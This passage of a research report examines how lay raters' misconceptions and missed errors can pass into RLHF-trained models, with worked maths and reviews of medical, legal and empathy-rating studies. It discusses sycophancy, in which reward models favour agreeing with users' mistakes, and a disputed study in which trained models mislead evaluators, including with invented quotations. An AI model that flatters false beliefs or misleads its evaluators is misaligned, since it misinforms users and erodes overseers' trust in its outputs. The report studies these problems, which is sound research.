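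Prelec and colleagues propose a cleverer remedy, asking people for their own answer and a guess at how others will answer, then picking the answer that turns out more popular than people predicted. When the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those who know that it is Harrisburg tend to know that most people don't, so "no" is more popular than predicted. Compared with majority voting, the method cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge questions put to workers on Mechanical Turk. It might suit questions about common-law marriage, since anyone who knows that it is a myth has probably also heard that many people believe it. But it needs some informed raters who realise that they are in the minority.

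### When only some raters are wrong

In the survey of England and Wales described earlier, 46% believed in common-law marriage. The other 54% would outvote them only if enough of them knew it was a myth. Suppose that of 100 raters, 46 believe the myth, 40 know it is false, and 14 don't know and choose at random. Then 53 prefer the wrong answer, which gives it a lead of 0.12 in reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* works through a shift of the same size, from 50% to 53%, and warns that a small lead can matter if it recurs across a whole class of prompts.

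If 46 of 100 raters believe the misconception and the other 54 all know the law, the correct answer's reward is higher by only 0.16. With 10 believers, the gap would be 2.2. A misinformed minority can therefore do harm even when it is outvoted, because it weakens the signal that would have corrected the model. And if some raters don't know the law and choose an answer by its tone, tone can determine which answer gets the higher reward.

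Pooling ratings from people who disagree can also train a model to produce something none of them wanted. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two people rating cups of coffee, one who liked it iced and one who liked it hot, and pooled their choices without recording who had made them. The trained model served lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted. In a similar experiment with text, one simulated rater preferred short sentences and the other long ones, and the model wrote many more medium-length sentences than either rater would have.

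In England, a couple does not become legally married by living together, however long they do so. Suppose half the raters know this and the other half believe that couples who live together are married. A model might offer a compromise, which is also wrong, saying that the couple may count as married depending on how long they have lived together. Suppose too that each half always prefers this compromise to the other half's answer, and prefers its own answer to the compromise 70% of the time. The compromise then beats each of the other two answers with 65% of the vote and gets the highest score of the three.

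### From scores to answers

In the last stage of training, the language model should maximise its average score minus the penalty for straying from the base policy. The penalty is 1/β times a standard measure of distance between the new probabilities and the old ones. The number β is the strength of optimisation, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

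Here x is the prompt, y is a possible answer, π_base is the base policy and π is the trained model. The trained model's probability for each answer is the base policy's probability multiplied by e^(β × the answer's score), then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one.

Suppose the base policy states the myth in 20% of its answers to the woman in Leeds, and each of those answers scores 0.85 higher than a correct one. The odds of the myth are then 1 to 4 before training. With β = 1, training multiplies those odds by e^0.85, about 2.33, raising the myth's share of answers to 37%. With β = 3, it multiplies them by 12.7, and the share rises to 76%.

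| Share stating the myth before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 20% | 37% | 76% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

If the base policy is evenly divided between the two answers, training at β = 1 gives a policy that matches the raters' 70–30 split. At higher values of β, the probability of the favoured answer rises above 70% and approaches 100%. Strong optimisation therefore produces something close to a majority vote, even though the reward model captures how divided the raters were.

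### The covariance theorem

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, extends this calculation from two kinds of answer with fixed scores to any mixture of answers and scores. Let g equal 1 if an answer has some unwanted feature and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem says that the trained model's rate of the feature differs from the base policy's rate by

Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(β·r), and both the average and the covariance run over the base policy's own answers. The covariance is positive if answers with the feature tend to have larger values of e^(β·r) than the others. In that case training makes the feature more common, and otherwise it makes it rarer or leaves it alone.

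When optimisation is weak (small β), the change is approximately

β · p(1 − p) · (mean score with the feature − mean score without it)

where p is the base policy's rate. This gives the mean-gap condition, which is that light training spreads a feature if the base policy's answers with it score higher on average than those without it.

The factor p(1 − p) measures the base policy's uncertainty. It is 0.25 when the model produces the myth half the time, 0.16 when it does so 20% of the time, and about 0.01 when it does so 1% of the time. The view in the previous section that the model already contains more knowledge than its raters have in effect assumes that p is close to zero on questions such as whether antibiotics cure colds, so there is little for raters to amplify. The view that raters are to blame for an error assumes that the base policy was uncertain, or that optimisation was strong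 enough to overcome its confidence.

Shapira and colleagues write that the amplification effectively disappears when the base policy is confident. That seems too reassuring when optimisation is strong. In the table, a base rate of 1% rises elevenfold at β = 3, and with the same scores it would reach 50% at a β of about 5.4. The researchers' own calculations used β as high as 100. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so none of these percentages is a forecast for an actual chatbot.

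The three examples probably differ in p. Health agencies have published the facts about antibiotics and colds so often that a large base policy probably gives the correct answer fairly consistently. Common-law marriage is less clear-cut, because it exists in Colorado and people often write about it without saying which country or state they mean. The landlord wondering about a tenant with schizophrenia is asking for advice that can't be looked up in a textbook, so the base policy might give wary and relaxed answers about equally often. If this is right, raters should influence a model's attitudes more than its statements of plain fact.

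Average scores can mislead when optimisation is strong. Suppose every answer that repeats the myth scores 1, while nine in ten correct answers are dull and score 0, and the rest are superb and score 5. The myth has the higher average, so very light training (β = 0.1) raises its share slightly, from 20% to 20.6%. At β = 1, the superb answers dominate and the myth's share falls to 4%. Shapira and colleagues give a general example of such a reversal. Strong optimisation can also spread a myth with the lower average score, if a few brilliantly written answers repeat it.

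### From biased labels to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues then work back from the scores to the labels. They use only pairs in which one answer has the unwanted feature and the other doesn't, since only these can separate the two groups. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the answer with the feature, which is 0.85 for a 70–30 vote, and then average over the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, this average equals the mean gap in scores. A positive average therefore means that the reward favours the feature and that light training will make it more common. This conclusion still holds if the formula fits the raters imperfectly, provided the bias is large compared with the misfit.

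Training can make a myth rarer even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose 85% of the answers containing the myth are plausible and beat correct answers 60% of the time, while the other 15% are crude and win only 5% of the time. The myth then wins about 52% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.10 because the crude answers lose so heavily, so light training would make the myth slightly rarer. Counting how often raters choose the wrong answer can therefore mispredict whether the myth will become more or less common.

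Shapira and colleagues, who study agreement with users, suggest two reasons why raters' log-odds might favour a false answer. Raters may like an answer that supports the user and lets her save face, even if they don't share her belief. Or they may share the belief and prefer the answer that matches it. This report is about the second reason. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that it is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, because a person who is wrong about the law will ask as though she were right and then reward the answer that agrees with her.

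*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found that people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred, and that a simple intervention could shift both the beliefs and the preferences. For example, a person who thinks a self-driving car is very capable may approve a short route along a cliff that she would reject for a less capable car. Her values are the same in both cases, but her belief about the car changes the label she gives. The study did not test misconceptions about medicine or law.

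### How often real reward models favour the user's mistake

To see whether such gaps exist in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from an existing test of sycophancy, which drew on TruthfulQA, the trivia collection TriviaQA and a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems called AQuA. In their prompts, the user pushed towards a wrong answer, either by suggesting one while admitting to being "really not sure" or by challenging the model's previous answer and asking whether it was sure. One user asked whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and said they thought it did. This is a popular misconception, like the one about antibiotics.

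For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct any mistake. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons of answers, then scored all 128. They ranged in size from about 0.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 7 billion.

On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected them. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the rest, correction scored at least as well. Optimising a model against these reward models would therefore make it more likely to endorse a mistake on many questions, though not on most.

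The researchers checked that prediction by having another model write several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement with the user's mistake where the gap had favoured agreement, and less where it had favoured correction. They also compared that model with a preference-trained version, which agreed with users' mistakes more often. This comparison is weaker evidence about the measured gaps, since another project had produced both versions.

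The main difficulty is that an instruction to support the user probably makes answers warmer and more assertive, and the reward models may have been scoring the warmth. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for answer length or strength of sentiment. The reward models were also much smaller than the ones large companies are likely to use.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the problem worse:

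λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) among the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among its correcting answers. In the Leeds example, the penalty is exactly 0.85, which cancels the raters' preference and leaves the myth at its original 20%. To get below 20%, the developer would need a larger penalty or better labels.

They proved that this is the smallest change to the trained model that meets the condition, but did not train a model with it. Earlier work they cite, by Papadatos and Freedman, reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar agreement signal when selecting among several answers. The practical difficulty is detecting agreement, because users often imply what they believe and answers can endorse it by omission. A strongly optimised model may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

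More preference labels from the same raters will not remove the bias towards agreement. Under the formula above, though, raters who reliably preferred corrections would reverse the gap, which is the basic reason for mixing in labels from specialists. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that no amount of preference data can remove the bias. Its argument is that asking which of two answers is better always mixes real quality with agreeableness.

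### What carries over to public misconceptions

The theorem applies to any feature of an answer, so the results about the covariance, the mean gap and the labels still hold if g marks answers that say common-law marriage exists in England.

Shapira and colleagues measured the 30 to 40% figure on prompts where the user had pushed towards a wrong answer, so it is not an estimate of how often a reward model favours a myth when the user asks a neutral question. A preference for agreement favours the myth when the user believes it and the truth when the user doesn't, whereas a misconception shared by raters favours the same answer whoever is asking.

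The two can add up. Suppose raters' belief in common-law marriage is worth 0.85 to the wrong answer, and agreeing with the user is worth another 0.5. With a base rate of 20% and β = 1, a neutral question gets the myth 37% of the time. A user who takes it for granted that she is married gets it 49% of the time. If she says she has heard that common-law marriage is a myth, the biases pull against each other and the figure is 26%. (This assumes that the base policy itself ignores her hints, which it probably doesn't.)

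The penalty could in theory be applied to misconceptions too, but it would be much less appealing. A detector for agreement only has to compare the answer with what the user said, although someone must still pick out the prompts where the user is wrong. Detecting misconceptions requires identifying which popular beliefs are false in every field and jurisdiction. A developer with a detector that did this could check answers directly, and would have much less need for lay raters' opinions on the facts.

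### Could a reward model learn to favour popular opinion?

A reward model might learn each misconception only from labels on that topic. Shared errors would then be a small problem, because few raters will ever see a question about cohabitation in England, for example. The problem would be much larger if a reward model trained on ratings that favour popular mistakes about colds and a few other topics learned to score popular beliefs highly in general.

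Reward models can learn general preferences from very little data. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes a reward model that preferred answers with lists 51% of the time, close to indifference. Adding biased examples amounting to just 0.7% of the training data raised this to 77.5%. Reward models can also exaggerate a mild preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined the training data behind four of them. Where only one of two answers had a list-like structure, human raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In tests, the reward models preferred structure much more often than that, although people who judged the same pairs liked it as well. The exaggeration is clearer with jargon. Raters had chosen the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models preferred it far more often than people did.

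But a reward model can detect a list directly from the text, whatever the subject, while it would need some indirect way to recognise that a belief is popular. It might use familiarity, since a model trained on a great deal of text can register how predictable a statement is. *OffsetBias* (2024) found that language models used to judge answers in place of people sometimes prefer an answer containing commonly known facts to one that follows the instructions more precisely. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research suggesting that human raters also favour familiar text. It found that training after the first stage makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favours predictable writing when judging. If the same is true of reward models, any preference for familiar statements would come mostly from the text used in the first stage of training, and little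 of it from raters.

Familiar statements are often true. The statement that antibiotics don't work on viruses is probably at least as common in written text as the opposite claim, so a reward model that favors familiar statements could favor correct answers about colds but wrong ones about common-law marriage. Raters also see many ordinary questions on which popular opinion is right, and some on which they recognize a popular mistake and reward the answer that corrects it. A reward model could just as well learn from these ratings to favor answers that debunk myths.

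A general attitude seems easier for a reward model to learn than a general belief in whatever is popular. If raters prefer wary answers about tenants with schizophrenia, the model may learn to reward caution about psychiatric patients, and apply this to bipolar disorder or to hiring. Caution is visible in the text, much as a list is, for example in advice to check references or warn other people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that subtle biases pass easily from raters to models, and that many fall outside the criteria developers think to give raters. It adds that formatting habits are among the easier biases to find and correct.

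The direct test would be to train two reward models on data that differ only in whether raters favoured popular myths about topics such as colds and diet, then compare the two models' scores for answers about cohabitation and schizophrenia. The studies of lists and jargon show that a few labels can have wide effects, but they can't show whether a false belief spreads in the same way.

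## Whether lay raters prefer wrong answers

Suppose a father asks a chatbot whether antibiotics will shorten his daughter's cold, and a lay rater compares two possible answers. The correct answer is that they won't, because a virus causes the cold. The rater prefers the wrong answer, that a short course should clear it up in a few days.

A rater who picked a wrong answer may have preferred a misconception, such as that antibiotics cure colds, because she believes it. She may instead have missed the error because she didn't know the facts or skimmed the answer, so the mistake played no part in her choice. Or she may have preferred the style of the wrong answer because it was kinder and easier to follow.

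A rater may prefer a wrong answer because she missed the error or because she believes the false claim. Her label looks the same either way, but only a widely shared misconception trains the reward model to favour the false claim even when both answers are equally well written. More time and a reliable source would help raters who miss errors, but those who are sure of a falsehood may not consult the source at all.

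To tell these apart, an experimenter needs two answers to the same question that differ in little except correctness, and needs to know what each rater believes. None of the experiments below meets both requirements.

### Choosing between a myth and its correction

The closest experiment used 266 misconceptions. Anthropic's researchers ran it in 2023 for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. About 75 of the misconceptions came from TruthfulQA and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks health and diet fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them with the help of web searches. The researchers warned that some might still be true.

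In each case, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared a bare correction, a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and an answer that agreed with the user as convincingly as possible. They generated 4,096 versions of the agreeing answer and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections, so the false answers probably had an advantage in style.

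Five crowdworkers then compared each agreeing answer with the explained correction. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no embarrassment to avoid, and they could not look anything up. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 followed a similar pattern. In the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time, or for about 15 of 33 misconceptions.

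The researchers ranked the misconceptions by difficulty using the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true, which has little to do with how many people believe them. The easiest group includes the claims that vaccines are dangerous and that climate change is a hoax, which many people believe. The hardest includes the claim that every non-constant polynomial has a real root. Hardly anyone is attached to a belief about polynomials, so a crowdworker who approves that claim has missed an error. The hardest group also contains some popular beliefs, such as that moderate wine drinking is good for you, so the trend mixes different kinds of mistake. But if popular myths were the main cause of raters' mistakes, it would be odd for raters to do better on the easiest group than on the hardest.

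The reward model's scores also point to style. When the alternative was a bare correction, it favoured the agreeing answer for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually favoured the correction, even in the hardest group. The misconceptions and the agreeing answers were the same both times. A learned preference for the myths themselves would have favoured the agreeing answers in both comparisons, so much of the 95% must come from how thin the bare corrections were. (An explanation can also change a rater's mind, so this isn't purely a matter of taste.)

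The researchers instructed a model to agree with users, then had the Claude 2 reward model pick the best of 4,096 answers to each prompt. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer still endorsed the myth about 75% of the time. Perfect selection would have cut this to about 25%, apparently because none of the 4,096 answers was truthful in those cases. This reward model had learned helpfulness from human comparisons but harmlessness from AI judgements, so its choices don't reflect only what lay people like.

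The list contains a lot about health, mostly diet, including the beliefs that going out with wet hair gives you a cold and that sugar makes children hyperactive. A few items touch on psychiatry, such as the belief that a person must be underweight to have anorexia. Law is almost absent, though one item is the myth that you have to wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing. The main results are grouped by difficulty, with no separate figure for health. The crowdworkers recorded only which answer they preferred, so we can't tell how many of those who chose a myth already believed it.

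The same researchers also examined 15,000 existing comparisons by Anthropic's crowdworkers. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most influential features, although no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness, as judged by GPT-4, also made an answer more likely to be chosen. Lay raters therefore seem to favour true answers on the whole, but a few dozen questions on which most raters were wrong would barely affect an average over 15,000 conversations on all sorts of topics.

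### Errors that lay readers don't notice

The clearest evidence of missed errors comes from medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, and the researchers used these judgments to class 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then selected 30 answers from each class and 30 by HealthTap's doctors. In the main experiment, 96 people from an online panel each rated ten of these 90 answers without knowing who had written them.

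| Lay participants' ratings | Doctors' answers | AI answers, high accuracy | AI answers, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People called 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid and rated them about as highly as the doctors' answers on the other measures. They rated the accurate AI answers slightly higher than the inaccurate ones on every measure, so they noticed some difference in quality. In another experiment with 100 people, telling participants that a doctor had written the answers raised their trust in the accurate AI answers but not in the inaccurate ones, which also suggests they could tell the two apart to some extent.

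One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied that it might help but wasn't guaranteed to. The doctor said no, because the trapped air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by putting a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3's reply sounds modest and sensible. Most people have never heard of the condition, so they have no misconception about it that the reply could match, and nothing in the reply would make them suspicious.

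There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the 87% figure. An answer could be classed as "low accuracy" without being wrong, because three "maybe" votes from the four physicians were enough. Those physicians also knew they were grading a machine. Six other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the doctors, so the doctors' answers are not a reliable standard either. Finally, participants saw only one answer at a time, whereas a rater who sees a yes and a no side by side at least learns that one of them must be mistaken.

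Some of the ratings may reflect style. Participants found the AI answers, accurate or not, easier to understand than the doctors'. The researchers found no significant differences in length, sentiment or a standard readability score, but these measures don't capture every difference in style. For example, HealthTap's doctors seem to have typed in a hurry, and one wrote that a badly rolled bandage can "gt a tight ring".

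A study of parents and other relatives in China supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than it first appears to. In *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions about feverish children to four chatbots. Nineteen experienced paediatric doctors gave clearly higher marks to the two versions of ChatGPT than to YouChat and Perplexity, which added web search to an older model. The 120 relatives, none of whom worked in medicine, gave higher marks overall (a median of 9 out of 10, against the doctors' 7.5) and showed no significant preference among the four. The researchers later followed up with some of the relatives, who struggled to judge whether an answer was correct and found even the plain answers too technical to read in full.

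But the researchers had asked the chatbots for shorter and simpler answers for the relatives than for the doctors. They had also removed 11 of the 120 answers as unsafe or misleading and scored them as zero. ChatGPT 3.5 lost four answers this way and YouChat only two, so the zeros could have hidden a real preference for ChatGPT 3.5 among the relatives. The five questions with the relatives' lowest scores all had a removed answer. One of the 30 questions was whether a feverish child needs antimicrobial drugs, which is close to the belief about colds, but scores like these can't show how the relatives took the answers.

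The doctors' marks give a better idea of where the errors were. The doctors scored the chatbots highest on whether to pile clothes or blankets on a feverish child to make the child sweat, which is a folk remedy, and lowest on whether to give another dose of medicine if the temperature hasn't come down. Eight of the 11 answers that the researchers removed were about fever-reducing drugs. So these chatbots, from late 2023, did well on the popular belief and badly on the details of medication, where parents have few beliefs of their own. This fits the view that popular myths are the wrong thing to check.

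### What lay people look for

Lay people may miss dangerous errors partly because they aren't looking for them. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked people to write criteria for judging a chatbot's answers about diet or school algebra. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or a tutor. Each wrote criteria after reading the user's request, then added to or revised them after seeing three answers. Five language models did the same exercise.

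The dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about diet safety before seeing any answers and 2.0 afterwards. The lay users wrote none at either stage. When one answer about losing weight recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule that answers should include neither. A lay user instead wanted more explanation of which diets help people lose weight and which build muscle. In algebra, the teachers wrote criteria about whether the answer used mathematical concepts and terms correctly, and the lay users did not. The language models wrote many criteria too, but these mostly restated the request or described what the answers already contained.

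Szymanski and colleagues' counts of criteria are less one-sided than their summary, which says the lay users cared mostly about usability and presentation. Before seeing any answers, lay users wrote slightly more criteria about dietary information than the dietitians did (5.4 against 5.0), so they did want facts. After seeing the answers, the dietitians wrote 4.2 criteria each about whether a reader could understand them, compared with the lay users' 1.8. The lay users wanted to know how much protein was in the cereal, but it seems not to have occurred to them that the advice itself might hurt someone.

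Each group had only five people, so these averages are rough. Writing a criterion is also different from choosing an answer, and a lay user who wrote nothing about safety might still reject an obviously dangerous diet. But the study suggests that if raters miss dangers because they don't think of them, instructions that name the dangers should help. A specialist would only have to write those instructions once.

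### How much training it takes to see an error

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) can't show what lay raters prefer, because no lay rater took part. Three evaluators compared ChatGPT 3.5's answers with those of an advice centre in Hanover, on 70 questions about medicines that hospital staff had sent to the centre. The "beginner" was a doctor with a year's experience who was training in internal medicine and toxicology. The "advanced" evaluator was a trainee in internal medicine with four years' experience, and the "expert" had spent 23 years in practice.

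It does show that choosing the better answer and finding the mistake are different skills.

| Evaluator | Preferred the centre's answer | Found a factual error in ChatGPT's answer | Found a factual error in the centre's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (1 year) | 69 of 70 | 46% | 6% |
| Advanced (4 years) | 68 of 70 | 33% | 7% |
| Expert (23 years) | 70 of 70 | 56% | 17% |

The advanced evaluator found an error in only a third of ChatGPT's answers but preferred the centre's answer in 68 cases out of 70. The three evaluators agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better, but poorly on which answers contained errors. One of ChatGPT's mistakes was to describe a brand of insulin as a painkiller. An evaluator could miss that and still prefer the centre's answer because it was better in other ways.

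This is encouraging for preference training, which only needs raters to pick the better answer. But the evaluators' preferences may have been influenced by knowing which answers came from a colleague and which from a machine. All three could identify ChatGPT's answers in at least 69 of 70 cases, although the researchers had removed the obvious clues. The evaluators had also co-written the study. Their near-unanimous preferences are therefore weak evidence of how well they judge content.

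The error counts are more useful. If they are right, even a doctor with four years' experience missed many errors that a specialist in clinical pharmacology caught, so a lay person would presumably miss more. But the beginner found more errors than the advanced evaluator, and with only one person at each level, the differences could come from the individuals rather than their experience. The questions were also unusually hard. Hospital doctors had sent in most of them because they didn't know the answers.

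### Does preference training make errors harder to spot?

If raters often miss errors, a model under training might come to make more of the errors they miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage. The evaluators had three minutes, could consult the passage, and earned more when they judged correctly. Ten students with programming experience judged short computer programs in the same way, with ten minutes for each.

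Preference training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. With a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes, evaluators' error rate in judging answers about the passages rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. Their error rate in judging programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. After training, the model's wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one case it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

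Later work undermines these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and especially easy for the model to game. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. That seems right, because the incentive follows from how the reward works, but the 2024 figures don't show how strong it is.

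Even if the figures had held up, they would have shown that raters miss errors, not that popular beliefs lead them to prefer wrong answers, because raters have no popular beliefs about an unfamiliar passage.

### Legal advice that people would act on

In law, the best experiments measure whether people would act on advice, which is slightly different from whether they prefer it. For *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 requests for help with traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real posts in an online UK legal advice forum. Three lawyers and ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered them. In three experiments, 288 people living in the UK read the answers.

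When participants did not know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's than on the lawyers', with average ratings of 7.23 and 6.74 on a scale from 1 to 9. A repeat with 78 new people found a smaller gap, 7.08 to 6.82. When the researchers told another group which advice came from a lawyer and which from a language model, the difference nearly disappeared, mainly because the lawyers' advice got higher ratings. In the last experiment, 110 people guessed the source slightly better than chance. Given one text of each kind, they would have correctly identified which was which 59% of the time.

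The experiments don't show whether lay people prefer wrong legal advice, because nobody checked whether the advice was right. ChatGPT's answers may have been better than those of the lawyers, who were unpaid and not used to giving advice in one paragraph. At least one answer looks doubtful, though. A user wrote that his father had a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer presumed that this meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns restrictions on particular roads. ChatGPT's answer used the user's name for the law and described the section as making it an offence to obstruct the road unnecessarily. A reader without legal training can hardly tell which answer to trust, and ChatGPT's has the advantage of sounding sure.

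ChatGPT's advice was shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, and harder to read by a standard measure. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred it because they took complicated language for quality. They also note that lawyers hedge, partly because clients can sue them, while language models tend to sound confident. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested neither.

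The effect of naming the source matters for preference training because raters normally compare answers without knowing whether a lawyer would endorse either one. If people are more willing to follow an answer labeled as a lawyer's, they are prepared to defer to expertise when they can identify it. A developer could therefore show raters a lawyer's note on each answer. For a lay belief about common-law marriage, the note would help only if raters trusted it over what they had always heard. None of the 18 requests concerned family law.

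### Emotional support and psychiatry

Psychiatry has the least evidence. The closest experiment is about emotional support and involves no psychiatric diagnoses or preference training. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. Three experts, a larger group of crowdworkers and several language models answered 21 questions about the replies, such as whether the helper had validated the other person's feelings or dismissed them.

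The researchers measured agreement between raters with a version of Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts. The language models came close to the experts' level. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one set of conversations, the researchers picked out replies that the experts considered dismissive. In 48% of these conversations, at least one crowdworker thought that the helper had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. The experts never disagreed with one another in that way.

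One helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a person's particular trouble as something everybody has. Only one of four crowdworkers agreed. Of the other three, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one that it encouraged her to say more, and one that it showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay people give the helper credit for meaning well.

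The crowdworkers seem to share an error, because averaging several of their ratings did not bring them up to the level of agreement among experts. An hour's training, given to crowdworkers in one of the four collections, was not enough either.

The crowdworkers' ratings may not be errors, however. For one collection, the researchers had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of the nine questions, the crowdworkers agreed with these people more than the experts did, with a median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11. If the person in distress felt understood, it is odd to say that a crowdworker was wrong to think so. Kumar and colleagues reply that both groups may have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings look alike. That could well be true, but settling it would take a measure of whether the person was better off afterwards. Until then, it's unclear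 whether a developer should follow the lay raters or the specialists in this case.

These conversations also don't show whether lay raters would reward a warning against a tenant with schizophrenia. The crowdworkers were biased towards kindness to the helper. A rater who thinks people with schizophrenia are dangerous would be biased against the person the answer is about, and that bias had no chance to appear in these conversations.

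### What has been shown in each field

| | Preferring a misconception | Missing an error | Preferring a style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Not shown | Shown, mostly for single answers on obscure points | Likely, but not separated from content |
| Psychiatry | Not tested | Suggested for dismissive replies, where the standard is open to dispute | Not tested |
| Law | Not tested | Not tested | People prefer a chatbot's advice to lawyers', for unknown reasons |

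The first column, which matters most for the claim that lay beliefs shape models, is empty. None of these studies showed that raters who believe a medical, psychiatric or legal myth choose answers that repeat it more often than raters who don't. It would be surprising if they didn't, since people generally prefer what they take to be true. But the effect could be anything from trivial to decisive, depending on how often other features of the answers outweigh the belief.

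The missing experiment would not be hard to run. It could use the myth of common-law marriage, since surveys suggest that believers and non-believers are both easy to find. Researchers would first ask people in England some general questions about the law, with one on cohabitation hidden among them. About a week later, they would show each person a cohabiting woman's question with two answers of the same length, one repeating the myth and one correcting it, and ask which is better. For half the people, the answer repeating the myth would be warmer and clearer, and for the other half the correction would be.

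If belief drives the choice, people who believe the myth will favour it however it is written. If style matters more, all raters will tend to choose the better-written answer, whatever they believe. Raters who admit that they don't know the law should split about evenly when the answers are equally well written, so their choices would show how much of the problem is missed errors. If believers chose the myth 65% of the time and everyone else 35%, about 45 people in each group, judging one pair each, would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Detecting a ten-point gap as reliably would take about 400 people in each group. A laboratory could run this test with the raters it already employs, and could add questions about colds and schizophrenia at little extra cost.

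## Whether differences between groups of raters survive training

To test whether differences between groups of raters survive training, a developer could train one copy of a model on doctors' choices between answers about colds and an identical copy on lay people's choices, changing nothing else. If the copies gave different advice about antibiotics, the raters' knowledge must have made the difference. If they gave the same advice, what the model had learned earlier probably outweighed the raters' choices. A limited search found no experiment like this with real raters. The closest substitute divides raters by gender, politics and ethnicity instead of by what they know.

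### The same models, trained on different people's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. The group was young and left-leaning, with about 44% aged 18 to 30 and 54% calling themselves liberal or rather liberal, against 19% conservative or rather conservative. Each person rated five answers from a chatbot without safety filters, all to prompts about gender, for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. Some prompts were little more than insults, and the researchers had told the chatbot to answer some prompts as a believer in patriarchy would.

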